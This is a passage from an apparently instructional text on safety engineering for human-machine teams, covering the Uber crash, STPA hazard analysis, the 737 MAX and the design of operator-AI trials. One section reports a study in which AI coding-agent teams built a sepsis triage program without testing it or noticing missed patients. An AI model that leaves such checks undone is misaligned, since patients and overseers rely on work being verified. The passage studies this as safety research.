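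The clearest software fault was in how the system predicted movement. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. Engineers could have found this fault by replaying recorded tracks and changing the labels.

The requirements were also incomplete. The software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Uber's training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. A reviewer who compared the training course with the software requirements would have seen the mismatch.

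Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Better software could have prevented this death. However, Uber was testing an experimental system, and put an operator in the car because it had to expect the system to make mistakes.

#### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers added the delay deliberately because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It gave the software a second to check the hazard and the operator a second to take over. If a collision was unavoidable within the system's braking limits after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

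The delay probably mattered less than it seems. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from impact, and the system's limits also restricted how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles an hour to between 30 and 35. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20.

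The plan depended much more on the operator, who got no alert when the delay began. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging. At the speed the car was travelling before the crash, it would cover nearly 60 metres in 3 seconds, but the final alert came less than 4 metres before impact. Even an alert at the start of the delay would have been too late for someone who needed 3 seconds to take control. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and start responding, so the role was feasible only for someone who watched the road constantly.

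#### Faults of role and procedure

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. These were real technical problems, but Uber did not replace all the protection it had removed. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car's original braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

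Uber had also removed one of the two operators from its test cars. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The second operator had also helped watch the road and served as a reminder to the driver to pay attention, but neither function was in the job description. The change looks reasonable if one considers only the assigned tasks, since the tablet had made recording a small enough job for the driver to take on.

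Supervision could have revealed that the arrangement was failing. A camera faced the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. These violations were a sign that the listed assumption "operators watch the road" was becoming false. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of her time in motion looking down. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

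The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator broke a clear rule by watching television, and she had the authority, the training and, if she had been watching, the time to act. One could argue that she is therefore responsible for the result and that no division of work can prevent this. But the NTSB also found that research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. She had completed this loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber relied on a rule that it seldom enforced.

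Uber's later changes addressed both kinds of fault. The software kept an object's history, allowed for jaywalking and no longer held back braking. Uber's engineers moved their radar to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It reduced the maximum test speed to 25 miles an hour, at which a car takes 5.4 seconds to cover 60 metres instead of 3.

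### Who is responsible for the whole?

Uber made the driver mainly responsible for watching the road and the passenger a backup. Such distinctions matter because members of a group may each leave a problem to somebody else, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether something similar happens among AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks on their own.

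In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of those 28. At $4,000 for each treatment and $500 for each discharge, the lowest possible average was $1,445.

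In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, all using the same underlying model. The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, with about 30 runs for each arrangement. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

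To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the program, which is usually what a manager wants, but no agent was assigned to check the whole program.

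Appointing a *safety lead*, one coder with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, raised the detection rate by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results. Having agents review each other's work, or telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, helped less and did not reliably close the gap.

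The findings were weaker on a second task, a program for recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, while the lead and the document together improved it by 8.5. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task, and the three behaviours explained little of the gap. The findings don't show that appointing a safety lead is generally enough.

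The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random, so the experiment gives good evidence that the arrangements changed the results. It gives weaker evidence about why, because the researchers only observed the agents' testing, noticing and fixing and did not assign them. The study also covers only one company's models, and none of the teams included a person.

The sepsis result suggests that the way a mixed team divides its work can leave a gap even when nobody is tired, bored or distracted. It doesn't show that naming a human safety lead would close the gap. The agent that served as safety lead could inspect and change any part of a small program, whereas a person might lack the time to check what eight agents produce, or might trust their reports too readily. People might also check less once they know that an agent is the safety lead. A test team could plant a fault that falls between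 two roles and record who notices it and who acts, with and without a named lead.

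## Analysing hazards before any test

A test team that wants to plant a fault between two roles has to guess where such faults might lie. Hazard analysis makes the search more systematic, and engineers can do it on paper before anyone launches a boat. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and feedback in a whole system, including its people. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps, which the harbour patrol boat can illustrate.

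### STPA applied to the patrol boat

Suppose the designers now let the operator steer the boat from the control room. The operator presses "take" to take the helm from the autopilot, steers with a joystick, and presses "return" to give the helm back.

#### Losses and hazards

A *loss* is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Fog is not a hazard in this sense, because the designers cannot control it. The patrol boat has three losses: death or injury (L1), damage to a vessel or quay (L2), and failure of the mission (L3). Its hazards include:

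- H1: The boat is within 20 metres of another vessel (L1, L2).
- H2: The boat blocks a vessel that has a permit or is in distress (L1, L3).
- H3: An intruder is in the restricted area and no boat is in its way (L3).

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component or a cause. "The operator is distracted" is a possible cause of H1, and listing it this early would narrow the search. Reversing each hazard also gives a constraint, so H1 becomes "the boat must stay at least 20 metres from other vessels".

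#### The control structure

The analysts next draw who controls what. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. In table form, the patrol boat's control structure looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour master | Suspends or restores the blocking rule | Telephone calls from the operator |
| Operator | Clears vessels, takes and returns the helm, steers | Camera picture, boat's position, a light marked "remote" |
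| Autopilot | Sets the engine and rudder | Radar, position and speed |

Every controller also has a *process model*, which is its picture of what is going on. A person's process model is usually called a mental model. The diagram doesn't imply that anyone obeys a command or that feedback arrives.

Drawing it may be enough to expose a flaw. Here, the operator and the autopilot can both move the rudder. The "remote" light comes on when the operator takes the helm, but it doesn't show whether anyone is steering.

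#### Unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* occurs when giving a command, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong length of time leads to a hazard. The analysts check every command in the structure for all four kinds. All four can apply to steering by joystick, because the steering continues for as long as the operator holds the stick.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
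|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Operator does not steer when the boat is heading for a kayak that its radar has missed | H1 |
| Given | Operator steers near another vessel when the camera picture is more than two seconds old | H1 |
| Mistimed | Operator starts to steer when the kayak is less than 36 metres ahead | H1 |
| Wrong duration | Operator lets go of the joystick while the boat is still moving towards another vessel | H1 |

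The 36 metres come from the braking formula given earlier. At 8 metres a second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared, the boat needs 16 metres to stop, and it has to stop 20 metres short of the kayak. If the kayak appears on the screen at 100 metres, the operator has (100 − 36) / 8 = 8 seconds to notice it, decide and take the helm, less any delay on the link.

One kind may have several entries or none. For example, the operator might also fail to steer away when the boat is blocking a burning yacht, which leads to H2. Each entry must describe the real situation, not what the controller believes about it, because the analysts consider beliefs in the next step. They also keep an entry when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail.

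#### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe control action might occur. The controller may have failed, followed a bad rule, received an unsafe command from another controller, or had a false process model. They also look for cases where a controller gives the right command but it isn't carried out properly.

For example, an operator might let go of the joystick to deal with a second alert, believing that the autopilot will resume steering. But the autopilot won't resume until someone presses "return". The "remote" light stays on throughout, so nothing on the screen shows that nobody is steering. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, such as "operator distracted", which hides how several factors combine.

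Each scenario then leads to a test case or a changed procedure:

| Scenario | Test case or changed procedure |
|---|---|
| Operator sees the kayak but assumes the autopilot has seen it too | Test: tow a kayak that the radar cannot detect across the boat's path. The design fails if any operator takes more than 8 seconds to take the helm |
| The link slows, and the operator steers by an old picture | Procedure: check the clock on the picture first, and order the boat to stop if it is more than two seconds behind |
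| The rules tell the operator to telephone the harbour master before taking the helm | Procedure: steer first and telephone afterwards |
| Operator lets go to answer a second alert, and the autopilot waits for "return" | Test: send a second alert during every takeover. The design fails if nobody steers for more than a second |
| Operator steers left, but the autopilot is avoiding a buoy and keeps turning right | Test: give opposing commands in empty water. The design fails if the boat departs from the written order of priority |

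Sometimes a design change would be better than either. Making the boat stop by itself whenever nobody was steering would remove most of the danger in the fourth scenario, although the team would still have to test that change. The same steps work for security if the analysts consider how an adversary could cause each scenario.

### An aircraft flown by a neural network

In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron began flight tests in which neural networks controlled a large uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-58A. Bowers and Thomas (2024) explain in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* that the aircraft and the networks came from separate programmes. Bowers was a flight test engineer with the squadron, and Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. They applied STPA after the mandated airworthiness and safety reviews but before the first flight.

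The aircraft already had several layers of protection. Its flight computer clipped each command to fixed limits and disabled the network if speed or altitude went out of bounds. The developers had trained the network in simulation to stay within the limits. The network could also disable itself, and the remote pilot could disable it at any time. The analysts assumed the network could do anything at any moment, rather than trying to predict its behaviour, and examined whether the protections would be enough.

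They found that it would not always do so. The limiters checked each command separately, so they would let through commands that were each within limits but dangerous in combination. They also took no account of earlier commands and could not stop a series of growing swings. The bounds for disabling the network were hard to change, so testers could check this safeguard only by flying the aircraft to its real limits.

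Other findings concerned the handover between network and pilot. The pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control in that mode. Bowers and Thomas describe the resulting confusion over who was flying as potentially catastrophic in the abstract of their original paper, reprinted in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The designers also included a scripted manoeuvre that levelled the aircraft before giving the pilot control, which was meant to make the handover safe but introduced new risks.

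The Department of Defense reports that the analysis uncovered 50 additional safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Many of the remedies had to be procedural because the design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas found such remedies rather heavy-handed and recommended using STPA during design. The work took three sessions of four, five and two days, including training, which seems little time for a programme of this kind.

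These numbers are good evidence that the mandated reviews had left gaps, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because no second team spent the same 11 days looking for problems in another way. A count of issues also doesn't show how many would have led to an accident.

### Teams that share control

Bowers and Thomas also give an invented example in which two controllers go wrong together. An uncrewed aircraft is low on fuel but aborts its landing because its software infers a strong crosswind from how it is flying at altitude. The remote operator could order it to land anyway, but has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, expects the aircraft to land, and sends no order. Ordinary STPA can find both unsafe control actions, since each is dangerous in its context.

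Hazards are harder to find when control is shared. On the patrol boat, either the operator or the autopilot can safely not steer as long as the other is steering. The boat is adrift only when neither steers, and an analyst who examines one controller at a time may miss that case.

Kopeikin (2024), in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA to such cases. The extension, STPA-Teaming, looks for unsafe combinations of commands from several controllers and considers four kinds of trouble with authority. On the patrol boat, they might look like this:

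- **Gap:** The operator has let go, the autopilot is waiting, and nobody steers.
- **Overlap:** The operator and the autopilot both move the rudder, in opposite directions.
- **Transfer:** The operator presses "return" in the middle of a sharp turn, and the autopilot takes over with a different course in mind.
- **Mismatch:** The operator has to let a burning yacht through, but only the harbour master can suspend the blocking rule.

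The analysts then look for causes in how the team works together, using Kopeikin's nine patterns of collaboration. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) lays the groundwork, starting from how human teams set up roles, shift authority and help each other.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Four controllers with three commands each, each either given or not, produce 2^12 = 4,096 combinations, even without considering timing. Kopeikin's procedure therefore works with abstractions and automates part of the search. An analyst of the patrol boat could similarly begin by distinguishing only whether nobody, one party or several parties are steering.

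Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case by the method's inventor, and a second analysis of a system has an advantage over the first.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies a related extension, STPA-Coordination, to a Norwegian programme that certifies people to fly several drones at once. Observers there saw unclear roles, poor communication, and people and drones working at cross purposes.

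### Pairing the decision loops of person and machine

STPA concentrates on commands, but many machines only give advice. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method that concentrates on the points where person and machine exchange information. It describes each as following a four-stage loop: observe, orient, decide and act. The two loops may run at very different speeds.

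The analysts proceed in five steps:

1. Draw the activities of person and machine side by side.
2. Mark every point where something passes from one to the other.
3. Go through a general list of ways in which such an exchange can fail.
4. Restate each relevant failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from looking at the exchange in two ways. One concerns the person, who may use the machine's output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The other concerns the output itself and consists of six questions:

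- **Accuracy:** How often is the output acceptable?
- **Bias:** Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** Does the same input always give the same output?
- **Stability:** Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- **Uncertainty:** Does the machine take account of doubtful inputs and report how confident it is?
- **Robustness:** Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions the machine was built for?

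#### The air-traffic example

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary airport where an AI program recommends changes to the landing schedule. They drew on a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land it earlier. In the example, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the program each work out where to fit it in, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

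The relevant exchange occurs when the controller observes the sequence the program has chosen. The recommended sequence could keep changing, the controller might not be able to make sense of it, or understanding it could take too long. If the sequence changes every 10 seconds and a controller needs 15 seconds to understand it, the controller will never finish studying a recommendation while it is still current, even if every recommendation is correct.

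Tracing forward to the consequences, the analysts find that a recommendation nobody can understand in time has no benefit. If this happens often, controllers may start to ignore the program, even when it is right. They may also over-rely on it, accepting its plans without understanding them. Tracing back to possible causes, the analysts find that the traffic may be near the limit of what the program was built for, or that small changes in the data may be disrupting the sequence.

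Each cause suggests a different remedy. The program could warn the controller when traffic approaches the edge of its design conditions, though Larwood and colleagues admit that this may be hard to detect. An unstable output needs damping, such as a rule that the program changes its recommendation only if the new sequence is better by a clear margin. Managers could watch for controllers who accept or reject nearly everything. A tester could replay recorded traffic with small random variations, count how often the recommendation changes, and compare that frequency with the time controllers need.

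The method is still a proposal. Larwood and colleagues do not give a fixed procedure for the tracing or compare the method's results with those of another method. They intend it to supplement human-factors and safety engineering. The list of questions is probably its most useful feature, and would help a team that knows its operators well but knows little about how AI programs go wrong.

### Comparison with component failure analysis

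Engineers have long analysed hazards by looking for parts that fail. In *failure modes and effects analysis*, they list each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. In *fault tree analysis*, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

| Method | Starts from | Good at finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes and effects analysis | Each component | Single failures with serious effects | A list of failures, often ranked |
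| Fault tree analysis | An accident | Combinations of failures | A probability, if the failure rates are known |
| STPA | Losses and commands | Commands that are dangerous in a certain context | Scenarios and constraints |
| STPA-Teaming | Combinations of commands | Gaps, overlaps and confused transfers | Scenarios and constraints for the team |
| Paired decision loops | Exchanges between person and machine | Output that is confusing, unstable or misused | Failures traced to causes and effects |

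The older methods are useful for hardware. Suppose the patrol boat's radio link breaks once in 1,000 hours, and the automatic stop that should follow fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the boat will keep moving without control about once in 100,000 hours. A harbour authority can use that figure to decide whether to pay for a second radio.

This calculation leaves out the scenario in which the operator lets go of the joystick, because nothing in that scenario has broken. Leveson and Thomas argue that people and software do not fail at random in the way failure rates require. That is a strong objection here to adding "operator forgets to press return" to the fault tree as a failure with its own rate. The operator lets go because the screen is misleading, and may well do so nearly every time a second alert arrives, so an average rate from quiet shifts would be a poor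 guide to busy ones.

Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident involving a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore kept the thrust reversers from deploying, as it should when an aircraft is in the air. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

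Leveson and Thomas, who developed and teach STPA, make the sweeping claim that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) provides further support, though Thomas is an author of this too. Specialists from US, European and Brazilian regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard process. They found flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and compared their findings with safety events that neither group had known about.

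The participants did the analysis themselves, which makes the findings more credible than promotional claims. But the conclusions rest largely on their own surveys and evaluations, and they did not carry out a full certification project. For a system with both hardware and operators, it seems sensible to use STPA for the interactions and keep the older methods for failure rates.

### How far to trust the results

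The quality of an analysis depends heavily on who does it. The Department of Defense warns that it varies widely between teams, depending on their knowledge of STPA and on whether experts in the system take part. Reviewers should therefore check whether people who operate the system took part. Thomas and Van Houdt want each team to have a facilitator, typically with years of experience leading large projects. Beginners have the most trouble with scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct them, partly to help new analysts who get stuck and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

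STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, which matters because its output can be large. Crombie (2025) describes a language-processing system whose analysis led to over 100 proposed mitigations. The analysis listed 86 scenarios just for cases where something goes wrong after a controller issues a command. A team can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but this doesn't separate likely deaths from unlikely ones.

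Leveson and Thomas defend the omission, arguing that people are bad at estimating the chance of unusual events and that project teams often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when they could plausibly occur. Calculated rates can mislead too. One manufacturer estimated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Even so, somebody has to decide which scenarios to test first, and that involves estimating likelihood, so it is better to write down the estimate and the reasons for it.

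A finished analysis also doesn't show that the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete", but that applies only to the categories. The analysts still have to think of the hazards, commands and situations, and the table will leave out anything they don't think of, such as kayaks.

Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have both missed, using a method ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it may have found about half of all the scenarios, which suggests a total of 60. Together they have found 50, so about 10 remain. The true number is probably higher, because some scenarios are easy for everyone to find, and two teams of engineers who have never worked a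 night shift will tend to overlook the same things.

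## Testing operators and machine together

Hazard analysts often have to assume how people will respond when something fails. Boeing did this for its 737 MAX airliner, and its simulator tests left out several alerts that pilots would face at once.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the original design, a high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger MCAS while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The pilot could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down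 again five seconds later.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) reports that Boeing rated unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". Boeing expected pilots to recognise the stabiliser's movement readily, trim the aircraft back at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off its electric motor with two switches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, and Boeing made them for all its models.

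Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the controls grew heavier and the nose dropped. But Boeing didn't simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor, so the pilots didn't experience the other effects such a fault would have.

Airline crews did meet them on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. On both flights, a sensor on the captain's side gave falsely high readings from around take-off. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. Then MCAS began to push the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

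A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same fault, and landed safely. They worked through three checklists, two of them for the airspeed and altitude alerts. Their captain cut off the motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and cut it off again when the problem returned. On the accident flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. The FAA then ordered an expanded procedure, which told pilots to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently cut it off, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest they had reconnected the motor by about half a minute before impact.

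The pilots' responses differed on all three flights, and none matched Boeing's assumptions. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the accident crews' actions. A reviewer of the design could also have objected to triggering MCAS from one sensor, and Boeing later added protections to the software. But Boeing had also assumed how pilots would respond, and checking that would have required a simulator trial with a false sensor reading and all the alerts it would set off.

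The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Three concerned existing aircraft. Boeing and other manufacturers should reassess their designs, considering every alert that could accompany a failure, and the FAA should inform regulators abroad. Two more were for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots and for rules requiring their use. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already criticised the available methods in 2002. The last two were for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts occur together.

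### Designing the trial

A trial should therefore introduce the cause of a failure and let its symptoms follow. It also needs something to compare the team with. Suppose the designers of the harbour patrol boat add a program that recommends blocking each vessel or letting it pass, and the operator makes the final choice. A full trial has four conditions:

| Condition | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
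| Operator alone | Whether the program adds anything |
| Program alone | Whether the operator adds anything |
| Both, when the program is right | How often the operator rejects good advice |
| Both, when the program is wrong | How often the operator catches an error |

Testers often skip the second condition because nobody plans to let the program decide by itself. Without it, they may credit the operator with accuracy that comes from the program. They should mix right and wrong recommendations in an order that operators cannot predict. People improve with practice, so half the operators should start with the program and half without it. No operator should see the same picture twice, but some operators should see each picture with the program and others without it, so that the easy vessels don't all fall in one condition.

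Testers must also decide when the operator sees the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to rely on AI. In 20 of them, participants worked in steps, typically giving their own answer, then seeing the advice and answering again. This order shows who changed their mind, but it also makes people think before they see the machine's answer. An operator with 30 seconds to clear a vessel will probably read the recommendation first. The trial should follow the order the concept of operations prescribes.

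Twenty of the 22 studies also relied on novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Tests with novices can compare two screen layouts, but they can't show whether a trained watchkeeper will catch an error at four in the morning. The DoD (2020) instruction on test and evaluation calls for actual operators to perform complete scenarios under controlled conditions before operational testing of the Pentagon's business systems begins. To be representative, operators should have the right job title and exactly the planned training, use the equipment they will have in service, and carry out their other duties at the same time.

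The machine must be representative too, which is harder if it changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and points out that an AI agent with a memory may change from one week to the next without a declared update. Testers should record the agent's version and memory contents for each run. The paper also warns that an operator's presence does not prove that anyone is overseeing the system. It does not assess ways to show that people can supervise such agents, partly because this requires experiments with human subjects, which the collected test practices did not include.

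### Human measures and their weaknesses

Accuracy alone won't explain why a team fails. Testers usually collect several other measures, each of which can mislead.

| Measure | Common method | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Freeze the exercise, hide the screens and ask what is happening and what comes next | The questions interrupt the work and teach operators what to watch |
| Situation awareness | Ask operators to rate their own | People who have missed something don't know it |
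| Workload | A questionnaire after the run, such as NASA's Task Load Index | Answers depend on memory and can hide a short peak |
| Workload | A second task, such as responding to tones | The second task adds to the load |
| Workload | Heart rate or pupil size | Both also react to other things, such as fear or changing light |
| Reliance | The share of outputs that operators accept, counted separately for right and wrong ones | An operator may have reached the same answer independently |
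| Time to intervene | The time from the first visible sign to an effective action | Averages leave out people who never act |

The last weakness can hide a serious failure. In the kayak test described earlier, an operator has 8 seconds to take the helm. Suppose 16 of 20 operators do so in 5 seconds on average, and the other four never notice the kayak. The average time to intervene is well within the limit, even though a fifth of the operators would have hit the kayak. A better measure is the share of operators who acted within the limit, which here is at most 80%.

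Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what people do, though they are popular because they are cheap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of how far they would rely on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An operator may also distrust a machine but follow its advice anyway for lack of time.

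Low workload can also be a bad sign. An operator who reports an easy shift may have everything under control or may have stopped checking the machine's outputs. Testers can tell these cases apart by measuring both workload and the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the operator accepts. Trials that deliberately overload operators need a separate design.

### When an operator makes the team less accurate

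Suppose the harbour program is right 95% of the time. Its operator overrides 2% of the right recommendations and catches 30% of the wrong ones. There are only two choices, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. The team is right in

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.931 + 0.015 = 0.946

or 94.6% of cases, slightly fewer than the program alone. In 1,000 cases, the operator corrects 15 errors and introduces 19.

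More generally, let p be the machine's accuracy, f the share of right outputs that the operator overrides, and c the share of wrong outputs that the operator catches. The team's accuracy is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c, which exceeds p only if c is greater than f × p / (1 − p). As the machine improves, the operator has to catch a larger share of its errors just to break even:

| Machine's accuracy | Team's accuracy if the operator catches 30% of errors | Share of errors the operator must catch to break even |
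|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.4% | 8% |
| 95% | 94.6% | 38% |
| 99% | 97.3% | Impossible: even catching all of them is not enough |

All three rows are based on the assumption that the operator overrides 2% of correct outputs. An operator who helps an early version of a program may therefore make a later version's results worse.

The harbour may still have reason to keep its operator, because accuracy counts all errors equally and some do more harm than others. In the 95% case, the operator is worth having if an uncaught machine error does more than 19/15, or about 1.3, times as much harm as a mistaken override. The operator may also handle situations the program wasn't built for, such as a burning yacht.

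People can do much worse than this invented operator. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and these overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. With only the plain advice, participants followed 67.8% of right recommendations and overrode 43.8% of wrong ones, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438, or 61.8%, which is 13 points lower than the AI alone. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

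### Planting errors

Testers can measure how many machine errors operators catch only if the machine makes some. At an error rate of 5%, testers need about 600 trials (30 / 0.05) to see 30 errors. The harbour concept allows at most 31 alerts an hour, so 600 trials would take more than 19 hours on watch.

The result would still be rough. If the operators catch 9 of the 30 errors, their estimated catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 48%. This includes the 38% needed to break even, so the testers could not tell whether the operators improve on the program. The interval is wider if a few people supply most of the data, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Ruling out rare failures takes many more trials.

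Testers therefore plant errors. If they make a quarter of the recommendations wrong, operators see 30 errors in 120 trials. But operators who keep finding errors start to look for them, and may catch more than they would in service. Psychologists have found a related effect in visual search, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones.

Part of this problem is easy to correct. Suppose that in a trial with 25% errors, operators catch half of the errors and override 4% of right recommendations. Their accuracy is 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 84.5%, well above the program's 75%. At the real error rate of 5%, the same behaviour gives 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 93.7%, which is worse than the program's 95%. This calculation corrects for the mix of cases but not for the operators' extra watchfulness during the trial, so their catch rate in real use is probably lower than 50%.

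Using more operators costs more but avoids much of the trouble. Thirty operators each judge 20 pictures, one of which comes with a wrong recommendation. This still gives 600 trials and 30 errors, but no operator sees enough errors to learn to expect them, and no single operator dominates the data. The wrong recommendations should come from the program's logs, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Afterwards, the testers can ask the operators whether they suspected that an error had been planted.

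### Nurses with right and misleading predictions

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods chose ten historical patient cases on which an AI's predictions ranged from very good to badly misleading. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate how concerned they were that each patient was heading for an emergency. Participants saw the patient's data either alone, with the AI's predicted risk of an emergency, with AI annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, or with both.

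Participants' performance improved by roughly 50 to 60% when the predictions were most accurate and worsened by around 100% or more when they were most misleading. The scores were based on ratings of concern, so a 100% worsening doesn't mean that twice as many patients would have come to harm. Annotations did not protect participants from a misleading prediction, even when the marked data did not support the prediction.

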